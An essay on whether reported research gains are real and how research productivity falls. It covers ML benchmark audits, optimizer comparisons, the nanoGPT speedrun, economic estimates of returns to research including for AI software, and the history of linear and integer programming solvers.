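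Unequal tuning has a similar effect. A team may spend weeks adjusting the settings of its own method, then run the older method with settings from an earlier paper. Part of the reported gain then comes from the tuning, which would have helped the older method too.

Chance can produce gains as well. A random seed determines a neural network's starting parameters, which affects its final score. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2%, and a team tries twenty variants that make no real difference, the best of the twenty will on average look 3.7% better than the baseline. Picking the variant that does best on the test set inflates scores in the same way. If a field shares one test set for years and journals prefer high scores, lucky results accumulate in the literature even if each team tries only one variant.

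### Audits of search, recommendation and image matching

In *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) found nearly this situation in search research. They collected a decade of results from two leading conferences, all measured on public test collections from TREC, an evaluation series run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Anyone could have compared scores across years, but researchers rarely did. Dozens of papers reported improvements, often statistically significant ones. But many of their baselines scored below the median system from the original TREC contests, and only a handful of the new results beat the best automatic entry. Armstrong and colleagues saw little evidence that the technology had improved since 1998.

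In 2019, Yang, Lu and colleagues examined papers that had used one of these collections and again found no upward trend. The best result was about ten years old. The same year, researchers adapted BERT, a transformer pre-trained on general text, to rank search results, and it clearly beat the old systems. Jimmy Lin, who had worked on the 2019 study and had criticised the hype around neural networks in search, published a recantation. Results had stayed flat because the experiments were weak and the methods then in use were limited, even though search could still be improved a great deal.

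In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach tried to reproduce 18 neural methods for recommending items such as films or products. All 18 came from leading conferences, but only seven could be reproduced with reasonable effort. Six of the seven often lost to properly tuned simple methods, such as recommending what similar users had liked. The seventh beat those simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

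In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim re-tested methods for metric learning, which trains a network to give similar images similar descriptions. Recent papers had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of methods over ten years old. Some had tested the new method on a stronger network than the old one, and many had used the test set to decide when to stop training. Musgrave and colleagues gave every method the same network and the same automatic search for settings, and chose the settings without using the test set. Methods from 2006 and 2019 then performed about equally well.

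Narang, Zhao and their colleagues got somewhat better results when they tested transformer modifications, since a minority of the changes did help. All of these audits could make a good method look bad if whoever reruns it tunes it less skilfully than its inventors did.

### Optimizers under equal tuning

Most developers of language models have long used an optimizer called AdamW, although many papers claim that a newer one trains models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They treated every optimizer the same way:

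1. Start from settings close to those its inventors recommended.
2. Change one setting at a time, keeping any value that clearly lowers the final loss.
3. Repeat until no single change helps.
4. Estimate how much more text AdamW would need to reach the same loss, and call that ratio the speed-up.

They tuned this thoroughly only on smaller models and used the results to predict good settings for the largest.

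Several earlier papers on new optimizers used AdamW with GPT-3's settings as the baseline. On a model of 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. A researcher could therefore have reported a twofold speed-up for a new optimizer that was no better than AdamW with a tuned learning rate.

When Wen and colleagues tuned all the optimizers equally, none was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Sophia, whose inventors had claimed a factor of 2, gave no significant speed-up on models below 0.5 billion parameters. Sophia's inventors had tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their code did not fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate unusually low and skewed the comparison. Soap's inventors had tuned the baseline separately and claimed only a factor of 1.4, the closest claim to what Wen and colleagues measured.

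The advantage also shrank as models grew. Muon and Soap were 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, Muon's lower loss no longer led to better benchmark results. Muon averaged 66.98% across ten benchmarks, and AdamW averaged 67.15%. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

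That prediction is uncertain, because good settings for one size of model are often wrong for another. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used a different rule to adjust the settings as they enlarged the model. Muon stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly disappeared when they used the wrong rule. Some of the decline in the earlier study may therefore come from tuning. A third comparison, by Semenov and colleagues (2025), ranked two other optimizers above Muon. Wen and colleagues think this is largely because that comparison used much smaller batches of text. Careful audits can thus give conflicting results about a gain of 10 to 40%, but none of the three supports the original claims of a general twofold speed-up.

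### Reasoning tests with thirty questions

In 2025 the same problems appeared in research on reasoning. Many teams trained small open models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and reported higher scores on the AIME, an American mathematics contest. A year's AIME has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. If a model has an even chance of answering each question correctly, its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of about 9 points.

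In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues retested many reasoning models under identical conditions. Scores on small contests varied by 5 to 15 points between random seeds, and many of the reinforcement learning methods produced gains that were small or indistinguishable from chance. Gains from training on stronger models' worked solutions carried over better to other tests.

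Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) checked the baselines in seven widely shared papers. Most reported a lower score for the untrained model than others had measured, often because of how the model was prompted or its answers were read. Some of the apparent improvement in reasoning may therefore have been better adherence to the test's format. Both audits concern small models and training methods that use little compute, so they are not evidence against reinforcement learning at large laboratories, where the gains have been much larger than the noise.

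### The nanoGPT speedrun

NanoGPT is a short program by Andrej Karpathy for training models the size of GPT-2. In 2024 the researcher Keller Jordan turned a program derived from it into a contest. Contributors train a model of about 124 million parameters on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss on a fixed collection of web text falls to 3.28, and the fastest time is the record. They may change almost anything except the data. Because the loss varies between runs, contributors must provide enough runs to show, with p below 0.01, that the average loss meets the target, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the contest's page.

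New entries normally start from the code of the current record, so a change counts only if it helps on top of all the earlier ones. The ten search teams in the example never tested this. According to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, 36 people had set 77 records by March 2026 and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds). By May the record was 81.2 seconds, and BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* has since reported 77.5 seconds for a version that an AI system produced.

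The table shows how much each record added on average, calculated from times given by Ecosyste.ms, METR and *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026), an account of the May record by one of the people who set it.

| Records | Period | Time in minutes | Average gain in speed per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–6 | June to October 2024 | 45.0 → 13.1 | 28% |
| 7–11 | October to November 2024 | 13.1 → 7.2 | 13% |
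| 12–16 | November to December 2024 | 7.2 → 3.80 | 14% |
| 17–21 | December 2024 to January 2025 | 3.80 → 2.93 | 5% |
| 22–77 | February 2025 to March 2026 | 3.00 → 1.43 | 1.3% |
| 78–82 | To May 2026 | 1.43 → 1.35 | 1.1% |

The time rises slightly between records 21 and 22 because the organisers changed the timing rules and timed record 21 again.

The average gain fell more than twentyfold, which fits the view that the best ideas come early. But 56 gains averaging 1.3% still more than doubled the speed, as the compounding view predicts. The record plateaued near 3 minutes until July 2025, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds within three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. The speed has more than doubled since the first 15-fold improvement, after which one commenter on that post had thought the contest was saturated.

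### Old ideas and new ones in the speedrun

METR used an AI model to help classify every record by where its main idea came from. Ideas imported from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adaptations of existing work gave another 3.0×, and inventions from the contest itself gave another 1.6×. On a logarithmic scale, imports account for about 55% of the total speedup and inventions for 14%.

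The speedrun also had a weak baseline. Its starting program followed GPT-2's five-year-old design, and most of the early records applied techniques that better-equipped teams already used. The 31-fold gain therefore greatly overstates how much researchers discovered between 2024 and 2026. But it is good evidence that many published refinements were real, since they worked when combined in a new program.

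Inventions became more common in later records, but their average speedup was smaller. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, the Muon optimizer, compared with a third of the next 57. Muon cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a 1.26× speedup. If all inventions together gave 1.6×, the roughly nineteen later ones combined contributed about as much as Muon alone.

In one example of a late improvement, three students at Yale set the May 2026 record by adapting a published method called exclusive self-attention. Attention lets each token gather information from itself and the text before it. Exclusive self-attention subtracts the part of the result that repeats the token's own contribution, because the network already carries that forward. The published version missed the target loss on every seed. The students then let each part of the attention mechanism learn how much to subtract,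 starting from zero, and applied the method in twice as many layers. This lowered the loss enough to cut 30 training steps. The figures below are averages of ten runs on the students' own machine.

| Version | Steps | Seconds | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous record | 1,440 | 80.40 | 3.2794 |
| Previous record, shortened | 1,410 | 78.76 | 3.2832 |
| Shortened, with the new change | 1,410 | 79.85 | 3.2787 |

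The change cut training time by 0.7%. Training the old version for fewer steps would have been faster still, but it missed the target loss of 3.28. With the same number of steps, the change lowered the loss by 0.0045, about three times the standard deviation between seeds. Someone who trained each version only once could easily have misjudged a change this small.

Most of the couple of dozen ideas the students tried failed, some because the existing program already handled the problem they addressed. For example, when the students let training adjust how sharply attention focuses, every setting returned almost to its starting value within 200 steps. Other ideas failed for reasons specific to the contest. Several optimizers needed more than 1,500 steps to warm up, which is longer than the whole run, and might do well in longer training. djdumpling also points out that a replacement has to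 beat a component that others have tuned for months, while an addition only has to beat having nothing there. Replacements in a mature speedrun therefore face the opposite of the bias in most papers, where the new method gets the better tuning.

### Which gains hold at larger scale

In October 2024, Jordan scaled the then-current version of the program up to 1.5 billion parameters. It matched GPT-2 of that size on a test of everyday reasoning for $233, while Karpathy's version cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. The same changes had made the small model train about 3.5 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, roughly 70% of the gain remained after a twelvefold increase in size, although the large model's gain was measured by the cost of reaching a test score and the small model's by the time taken to reach a given loss. Jordan expects some of the methods to fail in larger models, particularly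 those that restrict what the network can do.

In the essay *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach, who led the ablation study of the transformer, compares the main contest with a second one for a model of 350 million parameters. Total gains were similar, though slightly larger for the smaller model. Most of the improvement in the second contest came in a single step, when someone carried over the changes from the first. Gundlach estimates that nearly all of the time saved came from doing less arithmetic, and only a factor of about 1.1 from using the chips better. If so, most of the contest's gains did not come from the kind of hardware tuning that Byrnes expects to run out. But AI tools produced the estimates of arithmetic, and Gundlach found no change whose benefit clearly grows with compute, as the transformer's does.

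Muon, which came from a contest on a tiny model, has spread furthest and now works in models thousands of times larger. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) lists three large models whose developers adopted it: Kimi K2 (1 trillion parameters), GLM-4.5 (355 billion) and Arcee Trinity (400 billion). PyTorch, the software most researchers use to build neural networks, now includes it too.

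Nobody has established how much Muon speeds up training at a trillion parameters. A company that adopts an optimizer rarely trains a second model of that size with AdamW for comparison. Muon also needs less memory than AdamW, so a developer might reasonably choose it even if it were no faster. Kimi K2's developers used a modified version of Muon. Muon's adoption at a trillion parameters is compatible with the prediction that it has no advantage at 7 billion, though the adoption makes it unlikely that Muon is much worse than AdamW at scale.

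### Better training for older image networks

In computer vision, many known refinements closed a gap that people had credited to a new architecture. Around 2020, vision transformers began to overtake convolutional networks, which pass small filters across an image and had led the field since AlexNet. The standard convolutional network, ResNet-50, dated from 2015 and scored about 76% on ImageNet.

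In *ResNet Strikes Back* (2021), Wightman, Touvron and Jégou changed only how a ResNet was trained. They distorted and mixed the training images in more ways, used a newer optimizer and a different loss function, and trained for longer, which raised the score to 80.4%. DeiT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, had scored 79.8% in its original paper. The ResNet had received twice as many passes through the data as DeiT-S, but it also reached 79.8% with an equal number, so better training alone had removed the difference.

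Liu, Mao and colleagues then also changed the network's design in *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), which introduced ConvNeXt. They made one change at a time and retrained the network after each.

| Stage | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with its older training | 76.1% |
| Modern training | 78.8% |
| New proportions between stages and a simpler first layer | 79.5% |
| Separate filters for each channel, in a wider network | 80.5% |
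| Reshaped blocks and larger filters | 80.6% |
| Fewer activation and normalisation layers, and other small changes | 82.0% |
| Swin-T, a vision transformer of similar cost | 81.3% |

Nearly half of the 5.9-point gain came from changes to training. The order of the changes also mattered. Giving each channel its own filter reduced accuracy to 78.3%, and accuracy improved only after the researchers used the saved compute to widen the network. Moving one layer within each block also lowered accuracy until they enlarged the filters. Researchers who tested each step alone and kept only immediate improvements would have rejected both changes.

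These results weaken the claim that vision needed a new approach, at least for models of this size trained on ImageNet. They don't show that researchers would have found the refinements without a new approach. Liu and colleagues took many of their changes from transformers, including part of the training method, so they relied on the new architecture to decide what to try.

### What makes gains accumulate

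The speedrun and ConvNeXt differ from the failed literatures mainly in how people organised the work. With a shared codebase, each gain has to hold up when added to the earlier ones. In the speedrun, any overlap of the kind Gundlach and colleagues found has already reduced a gain before it becomes a record. A fixed target lets anyone compare results from different years. Reruns remove lucky results. For example, The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reported that apparent speed-ups from two AI models had turned out to be noise.

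Other groups have copied the format. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* describes a contest for models that make predictions from tables of data, in which the training time fell from 74.32 minutes to 0.92. In a contest on adapting an existing language model, the time fell from 11:57 to 1:44 in three days, and vineeth98 reruns every record three times with new seeds. These gains mostly reflect how little anyone had tuned the starting programs. Later records will be better evidence of how well refinements add up.

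When the target is fixed, people learn tricks that work only for that target. Karpathy's nanochat project requires improvements to work for models of several depths, according to its guide on Mintlify. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that many of nanochat's latest improvements came from the speedrun, so those have passed that stricter test. Reruns also don't catch every mistake in shared code. An AI agent discovered that the speedrun's program had been ignoring one of its settings, a mistake that human contributors had missed for months.

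A company that develops successive models in one codebase and tests each change against its current best model has the same advantages as the speedrun. This makes Amodei's account of frequent compute multipliers more plausible than the published literature alone would, though outsiders can't audit those multipliers.

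## How fast research productivity falls

The average gain per record in the speedrun fell from 28% to about 1%, but the records don't show how much work went into each one. Economists have tried to measure both effort and results, mostly in fields much older than machine learning.

The best-known attempt to measure how fast research productivity falls is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They measured research effort as an effective number of researchers, which they generally estimated by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so that a pay rise would not count as extra research.

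Their most famous case is the computer chip. The number of transistors that fit on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, a trend known as Moore's law. By the early 2010s, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, which disputes the usual reading of these results, chip density grew at a constant rate from 1971 to 2014, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or about 7% a year.

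Research productivity also fell in farming. Yields of the main American crops grew by a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research into raising them grew 6-fold to 24-fold, depending on the crop. In medicine, results improved at about the same rate as before while the number of researchers rose steeply. Across the American economy, productivity growth slowed despite a large increase in research.

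*Science is getting harder*, an essay on the Progress Forum, reports that several studies besides Bloom and colleagues' found that keeping up the pace of technology takes more and more effort. It calls the evidence on whether technology is slowing down ambiguous. According to *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, the economist Matt Clancy reviewed this literature and found fairly strong evidence for several signs of rising effort, including larger teams and longer reference lists. Patent data were more mixed on one of these signs.

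### The growth equation

Economists usually describe this pattern with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta} S^{\lambda}$$

Here A is the level of technology, such as chip density or training efficiency, and S is the research effort at a given time. A constant that only sets the units is left out.

The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more people work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is below 1, some researchers duplicate each other's work, which economists call stepping on toes. With λ at 0.5, doubling the researchers speeds up progress by only 41%.

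The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as the technology improves. If β is 1, the growth rate of A with the same team halves every time A doubles. If β is 0, past progress doesn't affect that rate.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

$$g_A = \frac{S^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

For this rate to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of research effort, g_S, and the bottom at β times g_A. Setting the two equal gives

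$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_S = r\, g_S$$

The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to research effort. It is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of research effort, once both are growing steadily.

Values of r can also be derived from earlier models. On a typical experience curve, cost halves when cumulative production grows eightfold, so r is one-third if cumulative production is used as a measure of research effort. In the thick-tailed version of Kortum's model, r equals the mean of the logarithms of efficiency.

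### Falling productivity with rapid progress

Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings. Density therefore doubled roughly five times for each doubling of researchers, so r was roughly 5. The same calculation gives much lower values for crops and for the whole economy.

| Field | Growth of results per year | Growth of research effort per year | r |
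|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 35% | 7% | 5 |
| Crop yields, 1969–2009 | 1.5% | 4.5–7.9% | 0.2–0.3 |
| US economy, 1948–2014 | 1.4% | 5.2% | 0.3 |

Research productivity fell by a similar factor in chips and in crops, yet each doubling of research effort produced at least 15 times as many doublings of chip density as of crop yield. This can happen because, when results grow at a constant rate, research productivity must fall exactly as fast as the number of researchers rises. A fall of 7% a year therefore shows how quickly the chip industry expanded its research, not how hard chips had become to improve. Measuring that difficulty requires comparing the growth of effort with the growth of results, as r does.

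A low r also doesn't mean stagnation. *Draft for comment*, another Progress Forum essay, argues that readers outside academic economics have misinterpreted Bloom and colleagues' paper, and that ideas can get harder to find without progress stopping. If the chip industry had kept its 1971 research staff for 43 years, the equation with r = 5 and λ = 1 implies that density would have grown about 1,000-fold instead of roughly 3-million-fold. By 2014 it would have been doubling every eight years instead of every two. Progress would still have been faster than in most industries.

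Whether ideas are getting harder to find depends on how one measures results. In a note on the paper, Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* accepts that they are if results are measured as percentage growth, but asks why that should be the benchmark. A researcher in 2014 added over 100,000 times as many transistors to each chip per year as one in 1971. But anyone who expects an area to keep improving by the same percentage every year needs to know how much research effort each percentage point takes, and that amount rose 18-fold.

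The value of r also depends on the unit used to measure results. If researchers measured chips by the square of their density, every doubling of density would count as two doublings and r would be 10. Comparing r across fields therefore requires measuring their results in a similar way. In computing, researchers usually use the factor by which a program's need for computing power has fallen.

### How well anyone can count research effort

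Critics have mostly questioned the denominator. The blog Nintil notes that the chip result depends on which companies are included. Bloom and colleagues tried several selections, and including Intel sharply lowered the estimate of research productivity. Their main figure is near the middle of the range. Nintil suggests that particular companies may have become worse at research, which would not mean that good ideas had become scarcer. Bloom and colleagues' figure also changed a great deal from an earlier draft, which put the increase in chip researchers at more than 75-fold. That increase would make r about 3.5.

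Measuring research effort by headcount or wages can also overstate its growth if new researchers are less productive than existing ones. Suppose there was one researcher in 1971 and eighteen in 2014, and each of the seventeen newcomers achieved half as much as the original. Effective research would have grown 9.5-fold rather than 18-fold, and r would be 6.6 instead of about 5. Part of the measured fall in productivity would then come from hiring less productive researchers.

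A field's results may also depend on research done elsewhere. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the price of artificial light, but it had fallen because of electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, among other inventions, and they could not assemble data on the research behind all of them. They reported only the cases where they trusted the data most. That was sensible, but it leaves out technologies that drew on many fields, where progress may have been easiest to sustain.

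Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) raise a more fundamental doubt in *Estimating Idea Production*. They fitted a version of the growth equation to Bloom and colleagues' data on the American economy from 1948 to 2014 and estimated r at 0.25, close to the original 0.32. But a model in which research had no effect on productivity fitted the data almost as well, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

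λ and β are hard to separate because research and productivity both rose fairly smoothly, with a correlation of 0.974. By Erdil and colleagues' rule of thumb, 67 years of such data are about as informative for this purpose as three independent observations. The data can support a reasonable estimate of r, but they are little help to someone who doubts that this kind of research drove growth.

The result from Erdil and colleagues means that the precise figure of 0.32 depends on an assumption that the data cannot confirm. They do not claim that research has no effect on technology, which would be a strange conclusion.

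### Whether ideas or markets are the problem

The Asterisk essay argues that Bloom and colleagues measured the adoption of ideas as well as their production. Crop yields, for example, rise only when farmers plant better seeds. If plant breeders kept producing better varieties but farmers did not hear of them or thought them too risky, yields would stall and research would look unproductive.

The essay relies mainly on a 2025 working paper by Teresa Fort and colleagues, *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, which used patents to measure ideas more directly. The average American firm's ratio of patents to research spending had risen by 50% since 1977. The data were too variable to establish a real increase, but they did not show the steep fall that Bloom and colleagues' account predicts.

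Patents might have become more trivial, so Fort and colleagues also counted breakthroughs, patents whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Firms produced three times as many of these per research dollar as in 1977, yet the stock market valued the average patent less. The essay connects this with evidence that less productive firms have been gaining market share from more productive ones. On this account, companies invent as well as ever, but the economy has become worse at rewarding the best of them.

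This is a plausible explanation for part of the slowdown in the whole economy. It works less well for chips, because density is a property of the chip itself and does not depend on which company wins the market. The same goes for most measures of AI progress, which come from testing the models directly. For crops, one could check it by comparing yields of new seeds on test plots with yields on ordinary farms.

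Bloom and Fort could also both be right. Suppose 18 times as many chip researchers file 18 times as many patents, while chip density keeps growing at the old rate. Patents per researcher have not changed, but each patent adds one-eighteenth as much growth. Patents are the better measure of whether researchers are still inventive, but growth is more useful for predicting how quickly a research area will improve.

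### Estimates for software

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for several kinds of software. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes by having versions play each other. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed per day and had about 255 measurements of the program's efficiency.

Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%, so dividing one by the other gives r = 2.4, assuming steady growth. Fitting the equation to the whole history instead gave 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the lower figure is right, Stockfish was improving faster than the growth in testing could sustain, and its efficiency growth would slow towards 19% a year (0.83 × 23%) if testing kept growing at the same rate. Here the data did show that effort mattered (p = 0.004), although developers may also have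 run more tests when they saw promising ideas.

For each of four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for the overall rate of progress. They measured effort by counting the people who wrote relevant papers listed in a public database.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Median estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–22 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
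| Reinforcement learning, 2015–19 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers (logic puzzles), 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming (optimisation), 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

One figure cannot determine both λ and β, so the analysis starts from very broad assumptions and uses the figure to narrow them. Under the starting assumptions, r could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.03 to 37.5. The intervals in the table are valid only if the equation is right and the inputs are good.

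The inputs to these estimates are poor. The two-year doubling time for SAT solvers comes from combining the usual pace of Moore's law with a paper's statement that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. For computer vision, the count covers authors whose papers the database labelled as both computer vision and deep learning. Few people worked on that combination in 2012, so the count grew quickly, doubling about every 13 months. If the relevant effort had instead doubled every three years, simple division would give r = 4 rather than about 1.4.

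Most of these intervals include 1. If AI systems took over the research, whether r was above or below 1 would help determine whether progress sped up or slowed down. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models that also fall on both sides of 1. According to the post, the measures of effort and results behind these estimates are very imperfect.

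Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a higher range for AI software, about 1 to 4. It starts from the 1.4 for computer vision and allows up to a doubling for techniques applied after the main training, which multiply the gains from better training, and perhaps another doubling for new abilities that efficiency measures miss. As a further check, it divides the median improvement across many families of algorithms, 28% a year, by the growth in American programmers and computer science graduates, about 7% a year. This gives r = 4, though the essay cautions that this figure is especially uncertain.

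The two doublings are judgements, and they raise r only if effort on the added techniques grew no faster than effort on training algorithms. Work on turning language models into assistants grew from almost nothing within a few years, so counting its results but not its researchers would make r too high.

The published ranges also do not confirm one another, because they share sources. Forethought took its figures for vision, reinforcement learning, chess and the two kinds of solver from the Epoch AI research that Erdil and colleagues describe. A follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, acknowledges that it and Forethought's essay draw heavily on estimates by Besiroglu and his co-authors. An error in the author counts would therefore affect all the ranges.

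### Counting compute as research effort

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and they have had much more of it every year. An estimate that counts only people attributes to them the progress that came from the extra experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists this among the main reasons to distrust existing values of r, along with the difficulty of deciding who counts as a researcher. It adds that these values measure only how efficiently models are trained, not how efficiently they run.

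A rough calculation shows how much depends on this choice. Ho and colleagues estimated that the efficiency of language models doubled every 8.4 months, or about 1.43 doublings a year. Suppose the number of researchers doubled every two years, and compute for experiments grew as fast as the training compute of notable models, which grew 4.1-fold a year, or about two doublings.

| What counts as research effort | Doublings of effort per year | r |
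|---|---|---|
| Researchers only | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| Researchers and compute, weighted equally | 1.27 | 1.1 |
| Compute only | 2.04 | 0.7 |

The same record of progress therefore gives an r well above 1 or below it, depending on how much of the work is attributed to experiments. If researchers and compute are weighted equally, doubling the researchers with compute fixed would count as half a doubling of effort, so the returns to researchers alone would be about 0.56. Forethought also halves its range, to 0.5–2, for a world in which computing hardware stops growing.

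*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) starts with a model in which compute is the only input. Compute improves AI systems directly, through larger training runs, and indirectly, by letting researchers find better algorithms. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is r, the total effect is 1 + r. With r = 1, half of all progress would come from algorithms, but all of it would depend on growing compute, so halving compute growth would halve the growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. When the paper adds human researchers as a second input, a rough calculation gives a reduction of 45% instead of 50%.

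Equal weights also assume that researchers and compute can partly replace each other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this as an empirical question. Extra researchers remain useful when compute is scarce if clever researchers can learn from a few small experiments what others learn from many large ones. But if every idea needs a large test, extra researchers soon run out of useful work, regardless of what r was while both inputs were growing.

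How fast research productivity falls was still an open question in October 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI could replace human researchers, but leaves a full account of compute's roles in research to later work. Historical data will not easily provide that account, because researchers, compute and efficiency all grew together. Better evidence would come from laboratories that gained researchers or compute but not both.

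## How older computing fields progressed as they aged

In some older computing fields, researchers can separate speed gains due to software from those due to hardware by running an old program and a new one on the same machine. In several of these fields, insiders came to believe that the main methods had little room left to improve.

### Linear programming

A linear program is a problem of finding the best plan, such as the cheapest diet that supplies enough of every nutrient, when the goal and all the limits are simple sums. In 1947 George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, which improves the total by moving from corner to corner of the set of permitted plans. One of its first uses was a diet problem with 77 variables, which took 120 person-days of calculation.

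In *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, Bixby (2012) recalls a general feeling in the mid-1980s that the software was fully mature. People expected faster machines but no further significant improvement in the algorithm, which was nearly 40 years old.

In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published a method for linear programming that moves through the interior of the set of permitted solutions instead of following its edges, as the older simplex algorithm does. AT&T largely failed to make money from the method, but other researchers connected it with earlier work and developed practical "barrier" algorithms. Karmarkar's paper also revived interest in the simplex algorithm. One variant, dual simplex, dated from 1954 but became a general-purpose method only in the years after the paper.

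Bixby measured the speedup of CPLEX, a commercial solver he helped create. Between 1988 and 2004, its software for linear programs became about 3,300 times faster, while machines became about 1,600 times faster. He timed three algorithms on each problem and counted only the fastest, so the software gain combines a new approach with refinements to the old one. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2017) gives the example of a planning problem with 1.6 million variables. On the same computer, the 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59 seconds.

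Progress then slowed sharply. Bixby wrote in 2012 that the standard algorithms had essentially not improved since 2004, and he said much the same in 2017. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared the best solvers from the start and end of that period on one computer and found a ninefold gain. That is about 12% a year, compared with 66% a year in Bixby's figures for 1988 to 2004. Some of the ninefold gain may date from before 2004, and some may come from using eight processor cores at once. Only two of the three old solvers could use several cores, and only in their barrier methods.

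The latest change came from running solvers on graphics chips. Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used them in 2020. *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (Mittelmann, 2019), a set of slides updated in March 2026, compares solvers on 65 linear programs. The fastest solver on an ordinary processor averaged 25.3 seconds and solved all 65, while the fastest on a graphics chip averaged 21.2 seconds and solved 64. A method called PDLP averaged 421 seconds on the ordinary processor, but its graphics-chip version averaged 47 seconds. The graphics chip costs far more, so the gain does not come from software alone.

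Overcoming Bias' *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* suggests that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for algorithms, but that most are hard to explore until better hardware arrives. If so, comparing old and new software on the same machine does not remove all of hardware's contribution, because researchers may have needed faster machines to find the new software.

### Integer programming

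An integer program requires some of the quantities to be whole numbers, since an airline can't buy 3.5 aircraft. Solvers for these problems use a procedure called branch and bound:

1. Ignore the whole-number requirement and solve the linear program that remains.
2. If a quantity that should be whole comes out as 3.5, split the problem into two branches, one that allows at most 3 and one that requires at least 4.
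3. Treat each branch in the same way, and drop it if even its best possible total is worse than that of a whole-number plan already found.
4. Stop when no branches are left.

The number of branches can grow exponentially, so anything that lets the solver drop them earlier may save a great deal of time.

By the early 1970s, commercial programs could solve real industrial problems this way. Bixby thinks their success caused stagnation. Mathematicians kept publishing useful theory, including work on cutting planes, which are extra constraints that exclude fractional plans but no whole-number ones. Some researchers modified commercial programs to show that the new ideas worked. Yet the basic commercial algorithms hardly changed until 1998, when CPLEX's developers set out to include as many of the neglected ideas as they could. The resulting version was more than ten times as fast as the previous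 one.

Estimates of the total gain vary widely. Bixby ran twelve versions of CPLEX on 1,892 problems and multiplied the gains between successive versions to get a factor of over 29,000. Koch and colleagues cite a study by Andrea Lodi that compared the first and last of these versions directly and found a factor of only 68.

| Measurement, with hardware held fixed | Period | Gain from software | Gain per year |
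|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs, CPLEX (Bixby) | 1988–2004 | 3,300× | 66% |
| Linear programs, best solvers (Koch and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 9× | 12% |
| Integer programs, version-to-version gains multiplied (Bixby) | 1991–2007 | 29,000× | 90% |
| Integer programs, first and last versions compared (Lodi) | 1991–2007 | 68× | 30% |
| Integer programs that old and new solvers could both solve (Koch and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 50× | 22% |

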